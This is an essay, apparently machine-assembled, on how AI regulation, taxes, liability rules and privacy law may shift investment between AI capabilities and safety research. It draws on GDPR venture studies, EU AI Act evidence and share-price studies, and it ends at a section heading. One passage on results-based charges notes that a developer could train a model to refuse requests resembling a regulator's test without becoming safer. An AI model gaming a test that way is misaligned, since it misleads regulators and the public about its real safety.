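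| 0.5 (complements) | −8% | −13% | rises from 10% to 10.4% |
| 0 (always bought in fixed proportions) | −12% | −12% | stays at 10% |

If safety and capabilities are complements, the tax shrinks the market for both and hardly changes safety's share, so companies would have less reason to fund either kind of research. Nobody seems to have estimated e for AI safety, and it probably differs between kinds of safety work.

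Fuel-saving combustion engines are a closer match for AI safety than electric cars are. They reduce the harm from each mile of driving, but they also make combustion cars more attractive. In theory, expensive fuel could increase research on these engines by making fuel savings more valuable, or reduce it by shrinking the market for combustion cars. When Aghion and colleagues analyzed fuel-saving patents separately, a 10 percent higher fuel price was associated with about 3 percent more of these patents, about 8 percent more patents on clean cars, and about 8 percent fewer of the remaining combustion patents.

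A charge that falls as an AI model becomes safer could increase safety research even in a shrinking market. A tax on all large models, regardless of their safety, would be much less likely to do so. Similarly, a fuel tax rewards efficiency because drivers who burn less fuel pay less tax, while a flat tax on cars makes cars more expensive without giving anyone a new reason to save fuel.

### Choosing between two kinds of AI

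Safety can also mean choosing between substitutes. For example, a developer might be able to do the same job with a model whose reasoning people can read or with one whose reasoning they can't. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models this kind of choice with AI in mind. In his model, two technologies compete for scientists and customers, and people can learn whether either is harmful only by using it.

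Gans compares four policies for a technology that has proved harmful: a ban on research, a ban on use, a tax equal to the harm, and liability for harm after it happens. Banning research does worst, because customers can keep using the harmful version that already exists. A tax does at least as well as a ban on use, because it still allows the technology to become useful enough to justify its harm. Liability does at least as well as the tax, because the tax applies only to the technology already proved harmful, while liability also gives companies a reason to worry about undiscovered harm from the rival technology.

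The advantage of taxes over bans depends on an unusual result that Gans calls doubling down, in which it can make sense to do more research on a technology that everyone knows is harmful. Suppose each advance in a technology is worth $10 billion, and using the technology causes $15 billion of harm. After one advance, society would be better off without it, but a second advance would raise its value to $20 billion, which is more than the harm.

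This works only if the harm stays at $15 billion as the technology improves. An AI model that gets better at programming may also get better at hacking, so the harm could grow with the benefit. Gans considers a case where harm grows in proportion to quality, which makes the technology worth using either at every level of quality or at none. Bans also become more attractive if the harm exceeds the value of even the improved technology, which is $20 billion in this example. People who support a pause because they fear a catastrophe usually have much greater harm in mind.

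In the model, if the government bans research on one technology and the other hasn't proved harmful, all the scientists move to the other. If it bans research on both, they have neither technology to work on. A pause on one dangerous way of training AI could therefore push money toward safer methods. A pause on every method of training more capable models would redirect money to safety research only if someone had a reason to pay for it.

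### Paying for results or for paperwork

*Regulation and Innovation*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, says it is futile to make sweeping generalizations about how regulation affects innovation, and stresses the design of each rule. For safety research, a crucial part of that design is whether the rule lets developers save money by making their models safer.

Suppose a regulator tests each model with a secret set of dangerous requests and charges the developer $20 million a year for every percent of them the model fulfills. A developer whose model fulfills 5 percent pays $100 million a year. If a $30 million research project could cut that to 2 percent, it would save the developer $60 million in charges in the first year, so the developer should fund it.

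Suppose the law instead requires $100 million of audits and documents a year, however safe the model is. The rule costs the developer just as much, but the research project wouldn't reduce that cost. The developer has more reason to fund software that produces the documents faster. Both laws create compliance spending, but only the charge based on test results makes a new safety method more valuable.

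A pass mark falls in between. It encourages research if developers can't yet meet it, as the 1970 car standards did, but gives them no reason to go further once they pass. If every developer can already pass, it works much like a paperwork rule.

If a regulator rewards results on a safety test, a developer could train its model to refuse requests that resemble the test without making it safer in other situations. The regulator would have to keep changing the test and checking it against what happens in real use. Checking is hardest for catastrophic risks, because there may be no past cases to compare with. Paperwork can help if it produces useful evidence, such as reports of accidents and near misses. Where no good measure exists, a government could begin by funding research to develop one, which would itself be safety research.

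## What did privacy law do to venture investment?

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. It restricts how companies collect and use personal data, with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue for violations. Economists have since measured how start-up investors responded. That response is the closest measured parallel to a shift of money from AI capabilities to AI safety, because GDPR made some uses of data less profitable and created customers for products that protect privacy.

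### Fewer deals in Europe

The main study is *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), by the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman. It covers venture deals from January 2014 to April 2019 listed in the commercial databases Crunchbase and VentureXpert. The economists used difference-in-differences to compare European start-ups with American ones, and then with start-ups in the rest of the world.

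According to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, the number of monthly venture deals in Europe fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States after GDPR enforcement began. A comparison with the rest of the world gave a similar result. Deals fell by about 31 percent for start-ups that depend more on data, and early-stage deals fell by 34 percent.

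Money per deal fell too. MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* gives early estimates of 17.6 percent fewer deals and 39.6 percent less money in each. Together those would cut total funding in half. But the same early work estimated that total funding fell by only about 15 percent, or $3.38 million from an average of $23.18 million per week for each country and broad type of technology. A likely explanation is that the per-deal estimate gives small and large deals equal weight. If small deals shrank most, the average percentage drop per deal could be much larger than the percentage drop in total funding.

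Even total European investment may not have fallen in absolute terms. *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR*, an article in the advertising trade publication AdExchanger, reports that European investment stayed flat from 2017 to 2018 while investment elsewhere grew by 50 percent. Much of the estimated loss is therefore growth that Europe missed, which is an effect of GDPR only if European investment would otherwise have grown too.

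Investors had two years' notice of the law, but its effects were much smaller between adoption and enforcement than afterward. Only deals in consumer-facing start-ups fell significantly before enforcement. One reason may be that investors knew when enforcement would begin but not how much compliance would cost. Many start-ups rely on platforms such as Facebook and Google, and many platforms didn't explain how they would comply until around May 2018. An AI law could have a similarly delayed effect if start-ups that build on a large developer's models have to wait for that developer to interpret the law.

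### American investors stepped back

An American fund probably knows less than a German one about how a German regulator will enforce a new law. In *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) tested whether this distance matters by grouping investors by location. Relative to the United States, deals in EU start-ups fell by 22.2 percent for investors from outside the EU, 15.8 percent for those from another EU country, and 12.1 percent for those from the start-up's own country. Money per deal fell by about 42, 36 and 28 percent respectively.

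That work began as *GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2019). Its successor, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that US investors led 20.63 percent fewer deals in EU start-ups after enforcement began, and that the money in those deals fell by 13.15 percent. For EU investors, the estimated falls were 12.98 percent in deals and 4.5 percent in money, neither statistically significant.

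The latest version of *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) reports a 19.2 percent relative decline in financing rounds with US investors but no EU investors in European industries more exposed to data rules. Jia is no longer an author of the paper, and Yongjang Kyle Seo has joined.

They use a triple-difference design, which compares Europe with America in both data-heavy industries and industries that use less data. Comparing only the data-heavy industries would attribute to GDPR anything else that hurt European start-ups at the time, such as a weaker economy. Suppose that before the law US investors fund 100 rounds a year in each of four groups: data-heavy and other industries, in Europe and in America. Afterward they fund 75 rounds in data-heavy European industries and 105 in data-heavy American ones, a gap of 30. In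 other industries they fund 90 in Europe and 100 in America, a gap of 10. Whatever caused the gap of 10 probably affected data-heavy start-ups too, so the method attributes only the remaining 20 rounds to GDPR.

The method's estimate can still be too low or too high. GDPR applies to any company that handles personal data, so if it also hurt the less exposed industries, the estimate is too low. If US investors moved money from data-heavy start-ups in Europe to similar ones at home, the estimate is too high, because the method counts that money twice, as ordinary difference-in-differences does.

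| Version | What the estimate measures | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 summary by Jia and colleagues | Deals with foreign investors, EU start-ups relative to US ones | 22.2% |
| Earlier 2025 version by Jia and colleagues | Deals led by US investors, EU start-ups relative to US ones | 20.6% |
| Latest version by Jin and colleagues | Rounds with US but no EU investors, in data-exposed European industries relative to less exposed ones and to the US | 19.2% |

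The estimates measure different things using much the same deals, so although they look consistent, they don't confirm one another as independent studies would. The earlier 2025 version emphasized that US and EU investors funded start-ups together more often after GDPR, which made up for part of the pullback. The new abstract instead emphasizes that US investors became less likely to lead a deal or invest alone. A lead investor usually puts in the most money and does much of the vetting, so European start-ups may have lost expertise as well as money.

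### Did the money go to privacy instead?

According to IAPP's *Academic report*, a news item from an association of privacy professionals, investment in European start-ups fell by 36 percent after GDPR, while investment in those focused on privacy and security rose by 50 percent. If investors responded similarly to an AI law, capabilities work would shrink while safety work grew.

IAPP took both numbers from AdExchanger, whose article draws on the 2021 paper and an interview with Wagman. AdExchanger attributes the 36 percent to the paper, but the publisher's release gives 26.1 percent and the paper's abstract gives no percentage. AdExchanger also reports that the number of European investments fell by about a third while the total amount stayed flat, so the 36 percent almost certainly refers to the number of deals.

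The 50 percent figure appears next to Wagman's comments and is not in the release or the abstract, so it probably comes from the interview. It counts deals from the announcement of GDPR, while the 36 percent figure starts from enforcement. Privacy and security start-ups also gained in the United States and the rest of the world, though by less, so GDPR can explain only part of the 50 percent. AdExchanger doesn't give the American increase, which would show how much.

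None of these sources gives the dollar amount behind the 50 percent, but other data suggest it was small. Privacy start-ups worldwide raised about $497 million in 2017 and $506 million in the first nine months of 2018, according to estimates from the investment tracker PitchBook cited in The Information's *Venture Capitalists Look to Privacy Investments as Interest Rises* (2018). If GDPR had raised the whole 2017 total by half, the gain would have been about $250 million a year. By comparison, NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of the earlier 2025 version, puts the loss of US investment in European start-ups at about $1.6 billion a year. AdExchanger also reports that privacy and security deals were too few to make up for the pullback elsewhere.

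This category is so small that one deal can look like a trend. AnchorFree, which makes a private browsing app, raised $295 million shortly before The Information's article appeared. If PitchBook's 2018 total includes that round, the round accounts for more than half of it.

The European market was smaller still. Sifted's *Privacy tech* (2021), a briefing from a news site that covers European start-ups, reports that venture funding for data protection companies had grown almost tenfold since 2015. But Sifted was tracking only 32 start-ups. Their first (seed) rounds averaged €1.8 million and their next (Series A) rounds averaged €9.8 million. If all 32 had raised both, the total would be about €370 million over several years.

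The total is much larger when it includes security as well as privacy. CDP Institute's *Privacy and Security Investments Neared $10 Billion in 2019* reports Crunchbase figures showing that this combined investment grew by 44 percent in 2018 and 11 percent in 2019. Those rates imply about $6.3 billion in 2017, more than twelve times PitchBook's figure for privacy alone. Most of the difference is presumably ordinary computer security, which companies would have bought without GDPR. Counts of AI safety start-ups have the same weakness when they include security products.

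### Compliance or new knowledge?

Some investors funded privacy companies before GDPR enforcement began. Sifted's *Cloaks for data* describes a $1.3 million seed round in October 2017 for Aircloak, a German privacy company. One of Aircloak's investors said GDPR drove the decision, because the law would restrict how companies could use data. Most other investors hadn't yet pulled back from European start-ups. A company that helps customers comply with a new law has good reason to raise money before the deadline, while those customers are preparing.

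The number of sellers also grew quickly. IAPP's *With hefty GDPR fines a new industry emerges* says that the association's directory of privacy technology companies grew from 51 entries in 2017 to 192 in 2018. The directory was new in 2017, so some of the growth may come from existing companies that had only just joined. Others may have changed little except their marketing. Bob Ackerman, a venture capitalist, told The Information that start-ups with only a loose connection to privacy were using terms like GDPR in their pitches.

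Of the 32 start-ups in Sifted's briefing, 15 worked on data governance and compliance, ten made privacy-first tools and seven worked on making data anonymous. The last group comes closest to safety research. It includes work on synthetic data, which is artificial data that resembles real records closely enough to replace them. What the companies sold matters as much as how many there were, because a company that helps others answer customers' requests for their data may be useful without discovering anything about how to protect it.

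GDPR therefore seems to have created a market for compliance and some new privacy technology, as the theory of directed technical change predicts. If the press figures are roughly right, privacy's share of European deals more than doubled. But a small category can double its share without gaining much money, and nearly half of the companies in Sifted's sample were selling compliance. An AI law could likewise raise safety's measured share of investment mostly by creating customers for audit software.

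### What faded and what moved

The fall in deals was largest in the first six months of enforcement, and only some of it continued into 2019. According to NBER's summary, the American pullback also eased over time, which suggests that investors partly adapted. A temporary fall can still do lasting damage, because a start-up that can't raise its first round may close before investors return. First rounds in Europe fell by 17.8 percent, according to the 2021 summary by Jia and colleagues.

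The transatlantic study covers deals only through December 2019, so it can't show whether the effect eventually disappeared. Wagman told AdExchanger that in a follow-up running through 2020, the pace of European investment halved in late 2019 and 2020. The pandemic makes it very hard to say how much of that drop GDPR caused.

Some of the missing money probably stayed in America. The earlier 2025 version shows that US investors did more deals at home and fewer in Europe after May 2018, but this doesn't prove that the same money moved. Jia and colleagues compare the resulting incentives to a prisoner's dilemma. A country with lax rules can attract or keep investment when others tighten theirs, so every country may choose lax rules even if all would be better off with strict ones.

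If a law in one country moves AI capabilities money to another, safety's share of AI funding rises in the first country but stays the same worldwide. This can happen even if the investors have no interest in safety, as long as they can fund the same kind of company elsewhere.

### What venture data leave out

Counts of deals are more complete than amounts of money. About a third of the records in the transatlantic study lack the amount raised, so Jia and colleagues had to leave them out when estimating changes in money. They also excluded investors affiliated with governments and universities, which can be important backers of early research.

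A larger gap is that databases of start-up deals omit work inside established companies. They don't show when a bank hires 50 engineers to protect its customers' data, or when a search company cancels a product because of GDPR. Patent records capture only some of this work.

Large companies may also respond differently from start-ups. *Regulation as opportunity* (Cao and Kretschmer, 2026) studied lenders and payment networks among the 500 largest US companies. Those with a larger share of the European market, and so more exposure to GDPR, had larger increases in revenue and operating income after the law arrived. A law can therefore coincide with less money for start-ups and more for big companies, though the study doesn't show that these companies spent the extra income on privacy research.

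That seriously limits how well these results apply to AI, where the largest source of safety money is probably the developers' own budgets. A law could lead a developer to double its safety team, or to move half of that team into compliance, without changing any venture deals.

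## Have AI rules moved investment so far?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The law sorts AI systems by risk and imposes heavy requirements on those it classes as high-risk. Between proposal and adoption, investors could expect the law but nobody had to comply with it, so any effect on investment came from that expectation alone. Researchers have looked for such an effect in start-ups, patents, medical devices and share prices. Their results conflict, partly because they measured different things.

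### Fewer start-ups but more patents

A master's thesis from December 2025 used difference-in-differences to compare the EU with the United States before and after the proposal, based on records of more than 55,000 AI start-ups founded between 2005 and 2023. It found a significant fall in the number of new AI start-ups in the EU relative to the United States. The result held up in several checks, including a comparison with the rest of the world.

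The main weakness is that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of the period after the proposal. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2025) found that after the release, start-up formation was 20 percent higher in industries more exposed to generative AI than in less exposed ones. If the boom helped American founders more than European ones, the thesis's method would attribute the difference to the AI Act. Suppose founders start 1,000 AI companies a year in each region, and the boom raises this to 1,400 in America and 1,200 in Europe. The method would give an estimated loss of 200 European companies a year, even if the law had no effect. Stopping the data in October 2022 would avoid the problem, but it would leave only 18 months of data after the proposal.

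In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion. They used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office, about 102,000 of them in core AI fields such as neural networks and machine learning. AI applications from the EU rose by 97.9 percent around the time of the proposal, compared with 78.6 percent for the United States and 102.3 percent for the rest of the world. AI patents also grew faster in the EU than in Britain, which was no longer a member.

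These growth rates compare 2021 with the average for 2016 to 2020. In a fast-growing field, patenting can fall in the last year and still be above the earlier average. For example, if applicants file 100, 130, 170, 220 and 280 patents in the first five years, the average is 180. If they then file 240 in the sixth, patenting has dropped by a seventh in a year but is still a third above that average. Much of the research behind the 2021 applications must also have started before anyone had seen the proposal.

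The comparison with the United States partly deals with this, because American patents were growing quickly too. But when Tomić and Dragičević moved the start date back three years as a check, they saw signs of an effect before the Commission had proposed anything. They interpret this as companies anticipating the law, but European AI patenting could equally have already been growing faster for other reasons.

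They also tried a synthetic control, which builds an imaginary EU without the law from a weighted average of other countries. The United States makes up about half of the average, and Britain, South Korea and Switzerland make up the rest, with weights chosen to match the EU's path before the proposal as closely as possible. AI's share of European patents came out 3.8 percentage points above the imaginary EU's. But when the researchers repeated the test as if each of the 11 comparison countries had passed the law instead, the EU's result ranked only seventh of 12. The gap could easily be chance, and the researchers don't rely on it.

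### Signals or subsidies?

Tomić and Dragičević also tested whether patenting follows a law or the years of announcements before it. They counted 17 EU policy documents on AI, including a 2018 strategy and a 2020 white paper. The running total of documents closely matched the growth in European AI patents. Once they accounted for this total, the arrival of the AI Act had no significant link with patenting. They conclude that companies respond more to a government's growing commitment than to any single date.

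This fits the theory that investors react early, but the estimate is too large to take literally. It implies that each additional document comes with about 60 percent more AI patents, after allowing for a steady trend, which is more than almost anyone would expect from a white paper. Governments published more about AI in the same years that companies invented more of it, and the AI boom probably led to some of the documents.

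The EU also accompanied the AI Act with a €43 billion program for computer chips and about €15.3 billion in research funding for digital and industrial technology. Subsidies and regulation increased so closely together that the researchers couldn't separate their effects, and they describe the AI result as the effect of the whole package.

The researchers treat GDPR as the cleaner test of regulation because it had no matching subsidies. After GDPR, privacy patents grew by 22.6 percent in the EU and 47.4 percent in the United States. Among patents with applicants from more than one country, or inventors from at least three countries, the EU grew faster, at 70.9 percent compared with 44.2 percent in the United States. The researchers use this filter as a sign of quality, but it may favor Europe, because a patent shared by a French and a German company counts as international while one shared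 by companies in California and Texas doesn't.

Their broader claim that regulation explains only about 2 percent of the gap between European and American research spending has little bearing on the AI Act, because it relies on a general index of product market rules and on data that end in 2023, before the EU adopted the law.

### Can both results be right?

A narrower study, *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026), examined approvals, patents and venture funding for AI medical devices over six years and found no sustained, statistically significant change after the Act was announced. The exception was in OECD data, where averages differed between EU and non-EU countries, but this doesn't show that the Act caused the difference. Medical devices already needed approval before the Act, so it may have changed less for their makers than for other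 companies.

| Measure | Period after the proposal | Result for the EU | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI start-ups | 2021 to 2023 | Significant fall relative to the US | Money raised, and work inside established companies |
| AI patent applications | 2021 only | Faster growth than the US, slightly slower than the rest of the world | Secret work and inventions nobody patents |
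| AI medical devices | Part of a six-year span | No lasting significant change on most measures | AI outside health care |

Start-ups could become rarer while patents increase, because established companies file many of the patents. If complying with the law costs $500,000 a year, it takes a quarter of the budget of a start-up that spends $2 million, but a negligible share of a large manufacturer's. The founder may give up or move, while the manufacturer keeps its laboratory and faces fewer competitors.

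Share prices give some support to this explanation. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, studied how investors reacted to the April 2021 proposal. Companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster AI hiring had higher returns around the announcement. The effect was stronger for companies with high-risk AI or compliance experience. Investors apparently expected companies that already knew how to deal with EU regulators to gain an advantage. The study compared companies with one another, so it doesn't show whether the proposal raised or lowered the value of AI companies as a whole.

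Patent data also give only weak evidence that European AI work is moving to America. Every year from 2018 to 2022, European applicants filed more AI patents with American inventors than American applicants filed with European inventors. Tomić and Dragičević see this as the reverse of a brain drain. But the difference shrank from about 47 patents to 22, mainly because American applicants more than doubled their filings with European inventors.

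A few deals dominate total venture funding, though it seems a more direct measure than any of these. According to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), computing infrastructure received 65 percent of European AI venture capital in 2025. A single entry accounts for most of that 65 percent, and the share for EU member states alone is 28 percent. Funding in those countries also hadn't risen back above its 2021 level. A researcher could therefore find a boom after the AI Act by including the rest of Europe, but would find none in the EU alone.

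### How far can surveys be trusted?

Many of the strongest claims about the AI Act come from surveys. In *AI Act Impact Survey*, conducted for appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI, Liebl and Klein asked about the Act's effects on start-ups. They warned that Europe could lose its power to innovate because of an imbalance in the debate. Their survey page also quotes a manager at a French AI association who said that affected companies were considering leaving the EU. A company can consider leaving without spending or giving up anything, and it has a reason to say so while lawmakers are still negotiating.

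Reports of what companies have already done are somewhat better evidence. The App Association, a trade group, surveyed small technology companies in 2025. *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) reported that regulation had delayed product development at nearly 60 percent of the European companies and 44 percent of the American ones. The United States has no comparable national AI law, so the difference of about 16 percentage points is a better guide to Europe's extra burden than the 60 percent, though it may also reflect privacy law and other rules as well as the AI Act.

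A third of the European companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply, largely because of data handling and safety checks. The App Association counts this as a drawback of regulation, but if some of the features were unsafe, removing them was the purpose of the rules. The survey doesn't show how many features were unsafe, or whether the companies spent anything on making them safer.

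Companies may also overestimate how much a law will affect them. FII Institute's *Politics Is Local but AI Is Everywhere* compares the European Commission's estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems would be high-risk with a study in which nearly a third of EU AI start-ups thought their own systems would be. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because start-ups may concentrate in fields such as health care, where more systems are high-risk. But if many of the start-ups were wrong, they and their investors would have reacted to a stricter law than the one the EU was writing. Clear guidance could then have reversed some of the effect on investment without changing the rules.

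The best use of a survey would be to ask venture funds about their plans and check their deals two years later. Until someone does that, stated plans are reasonable evidence of what worries investors but poor evidence of how much money will move.

### What American share prices show

Share prices reflect investors' decisions, often within minutes of an announcement. *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Kris Shen, 2025) uses them to study President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The paper measures each company's exposure to AI by how often managers and analysts used AI terms in conference calls. Over the ten days after the order, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies did 1.84 percent worse than shares in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for movements in the whole market.

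The gap shrank when Kris Shen left out large companies, which suggests that investors expected the order to matter most for companies already heavily involved in AI. After the launch of ChatGPT, the most exposed companies did 1.49 percent better than the least exposed, so the order seems to have had an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction. But this is one event, and any other bad news for technology companies in those ten days would look like an effect of the order. President Trump revoked the order in early 2025.

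In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Yanhui Shen (2026) sorts 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk from a decade of news into topics, matches the topics to a standard list of AI risks, and measures how strongly each company's share price moves with news of each kind. Of the four kinds of risk with enough news to test, only misinformation had a reliable link with returns. After standard adjustments, shares that rose most with this news earned 0.49 to 0.57 percent a month more (about 6 to 7 percent a year) than those that rose least.

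The "misinformation" label is misleading, because the biggest peaks in this news came mostly from stories about AI policy, such as the AI Act, executive orders and voluntary safety commitments. Yanhui Shen argues that these stories gave investors a clearer idea of what the rules would be. On this view, companies whose shares rise with such news do badly when policy is unclear, and investors demand a higher return for holding them. These companies also tend to invest more. If Shen is right, unclear policy makes it more expensive for them to raise money, even before any rule exists.

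The two results are compatible, because an executive order can lower expected profits at the companies it covers while also making policy more predictable. But the interpretation of the news result came after the statistical test, and sorting the articles differently might have put the policy stories in a different group. Among 526 AI announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024, references to EU rules such as the AI Act made no significant difference to how share prices reacted.

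Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9 percent worse during the ban than less exposed ones. The more exposed companies were mostly ones that might use the technology, so the result measures the cost of losing access to an existing product. A pause on training new models would leave existing ones available, and its main cost would fall on developers and their suppliers.

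No event study seems to exist for SB 1047, the California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A good one would be difficult to do because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time, and the bill would have affected only a small part of the business of large companies such as Alphabet. Prediction markets could help, as they did for the Waxman-Markey climate bill, if enough people bet on whether SB 1047 would become law.

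### Did a lighter federal touch attract money?

Investors in American AI received the opposite signal in December 2025, when President Trump signed an order meant to limit state AI laws by suing states and withholding federal funds. Gunderson Dettmer's *2026 AI Laws Update* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that the order didn't immediately overrule any state law. A start-up in California still had to follow the state's rules, but was now less sure they would survive in court.

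Two months after the order, AI start-ups raised a record amount for a single month. This is weak evidence that the order increased investment, because most of the money went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo, which had probably been negotiating with investors for some time. The order also applied to the whole country and the boom was worldwide, so there is no good comparison group.

Federal policy in 2026 hasn't been consistently hands-off either. GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions* describes how Anthropic suspended public access to its Fable model after the government imposed export controls. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had to cut off everyone to comply. Investors who had expected no federal interference would have learned that the government could take a leading product off the market. Nobody seems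 to have measured how investors responded to either signal.

### Does a data center freeze stop money or move it?

A local construction ban tests whether rules move investment in physical infrastructure. In July 2026 New York became the first US state to freeze the construction of large data centers. The governor's order suspends state environmental permits for a year for facilities able to use 50 megawatts or more, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center*. The state will use the time to write rules on the facilities' effects. The order exempts projects whose permit applications the state had already deemed complete (Randolph, 2026, *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*).

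Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the projects in the state's pipeline at $10 billion, but much of this was still at an early stage. Developers had also asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid. The pipeline is worth less than $1 billion per gigawatt requested, and building a gigawatt of data centers costs many times that. Most of the requests therefore probably lacked committed funding, and counting them all as investment lost to the moratorium would greatly exaggerate its effect.

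The industry can also easily do without New York. The state has the second-highest commercial electricity rate in North America, and Izaguirre (2026), in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first to*, notes that it hadn't been a destination for the biggest facilities. Maine came close to a similar freeze earlier in the year, but its governor vetoed the bill because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill. If freezes are adopted mainly in states with few projects to stop, it will be hard to predict from their measured effects what a freeze would do in a state with many data centers.

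A developer with a blocked project can cancel it, wait for the freeze to end or build somewhere else. After less than five months, outsiders can't yet tell a cancelled project from a delayed one. Moving should be attractive whenever another site would add less cost than a year's delay. In the earlier data center example about the value of waiting, a year's delay cost $1 billion in profit, so the company would move if another site cost up to $1 billion more. Moving is easier for a data center than for a shop or a power plant because a model trained in Texas can serve customers in New York.

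Uncertainty about what comes after the freeze gives developers another reason to leave. Bisnow reports that the governor also wants to repeal sales tax exemptions for data centers, which would raise costs permanently. The legislature had passed its own moratorium in June, with a threshold of only 20 megawatts. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that by early December a state bill with strict rules for data centers was on its way to the governor. At least one very large project has escaped the freeze, according to Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers*. A developer might reasonably conclude that the outcome depends as much on politics as on the written rules.

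Developers find it harder to relocate data centers as more communities reject them. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in ten US states on November 3, 2026, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. A developer rejected in one county can try the next. If that county also refuses, the developer has to look farther away, pay more for power or wait, and at some point total construction falls. Nobody seems to have shown that the United States has reached that point.

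Towns that narrowly approve a ban should resemble towns that narrowly reject one, so a later difference in construction probably comes from the ban. The November votes allow few such comparisons because the industry won almost nowhere. Following individual projects would work better. Researchers could list every site that lost its permit or local approval and record whether the same developer applied elsewhere for a similar amount of power within a year or two.

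### No study separates safety from capabilities

None of these studies separates investment in safety from investment in capabilities. The thesis counts both companies that test models for dangerous abilities and companies that train models as AI start-ups. The patent study's core AI category covers techniques such as neural networks, whatever they are used for. Yanhui Shen's list of risks includes AI system safety, but the sorting method produced no usable measure of news about it. A data center freeze affects every use of the building, including safety research.

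Researchers could make a first attempt at measuring this with existing records of venture deals. They would classify each start-up by what it sold before the law (safety research, compliance tools, ordinary security or capabilities). They could then compare safety start-ups with capabilities start-ups, using the triple-difference method that Jin and colleagues used to compare data-heavy industries with others under GDPR.

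There are so few safety start-ups that it would be hard to tell whether a law had changed investment in them. Suppose investors made 20 deals with European safety start-ups in the two years before a law and 30 in the two years after. If deals arrive independently, the standard error of the change is about the square root of 50, or 7. The increase of 10 is less than one and a half standard errors, so even a 50 percent rise could easily be due to chance.

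Job advertisements would provide far more observations. They have dates and locations, and they usually describe the work well enough to tell an alignment researcher from a compliance officer or an engineer who trains larger models. A researcher could check whether the mix of jobs changed after the AI Act proposal, the Biden order or the debate over SB 1047. But advertisements don't show how much compute each team receives, and some companies hire without advertising.

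Only the developers have the records needed to study the largest source of safety money. If they published the compute totals that Dean and Larsen propose, along with staff costs, researchers could see whether spending changed after a regulatory signal. Since most signals reach every frontier developer at once, researchers would also need to know how exposed each one is, for example from the share of its sales made in the EU. They could then test whether the more exposed developers changed their spending more, much as Baker and colleagues did with companies that sell to the government. The result would still be uncertain because there are so few frontier developers, but it would cover the largest source of safety money.

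## Does liability pay for safety research or drive companies out?

A liability regime is the set of rules that determines who pays when a product causes harm. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to spend money on preventing them, and it can choose how. If it expects to pay too much, it can also stop selling the product. Makers of vaccines and medical devices have both spent money on prevention and stopped selling products.

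### How much safety is worth buying?

Viscusi explains in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that a company bears the full cost of an unsafe product when the damages it pays equal the harm. The company should then increase its safety spending until the last dollar saves only a dollar in expected damages.

Suppose an AI company sells a model that could cause a $1 billion accident in the coming year. The table shows the company's expected total cost, which is its safety spending, plus the chance of an accident multiplied by what the company would pay if one happened.

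| Safety spending | Chance of accident | Cost if it can pay $1bn | Cost if it can pay $400m | Cost if it can pay $200m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100m | $40m | **$20m** |
| $10m | 6% | $70m | **$34m** | $22m |
| $20m | 4% | **$60m** | $36m | $28m |
| $30m | 3.2% | $62m | $43m | $36m |

A company that can pay damages in full spends $20 million on safety research. The first $10 million cuts its expected damages by $40 million and the second cuts them by $20 million, but a third would cut them by only $8 million. The research and the remaining $40 million in expected damages bring its lowest total cost to $60 million, so it will leave the market if it expects to earn less than that from the model.

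It is good for a company to leave the market if its model does more harm than good. But the company considers only its own earnings, so if the model also benefits people who don't pay for it, liability can drive out a product that society would be better off keeping.

### When a company can't pay

The economist Steven Shavell described the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A company can't lose more than it has, so it ignores any harm beyond that amount. In the example, a company worth $400 million spends only $10 million on safety. A company worth $200 million spends nothing, because the first $10 million would save it only $8 million. Because its expected cost is only $20 million, it may also stay in the market when a richer company would leave.

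Liability is weakest against the largest harms. A leading AI developer could pay for most accidents, but not for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Once an accident is large enough to bankrupt the developer, one ten times worse would cost it nothing more. A much smaller accident would bankrupt a start-up. Liability did best in Gans's comparison of policies, but it would lose much of its advantage if companies couldn't pay the damages.

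### What liability did to research

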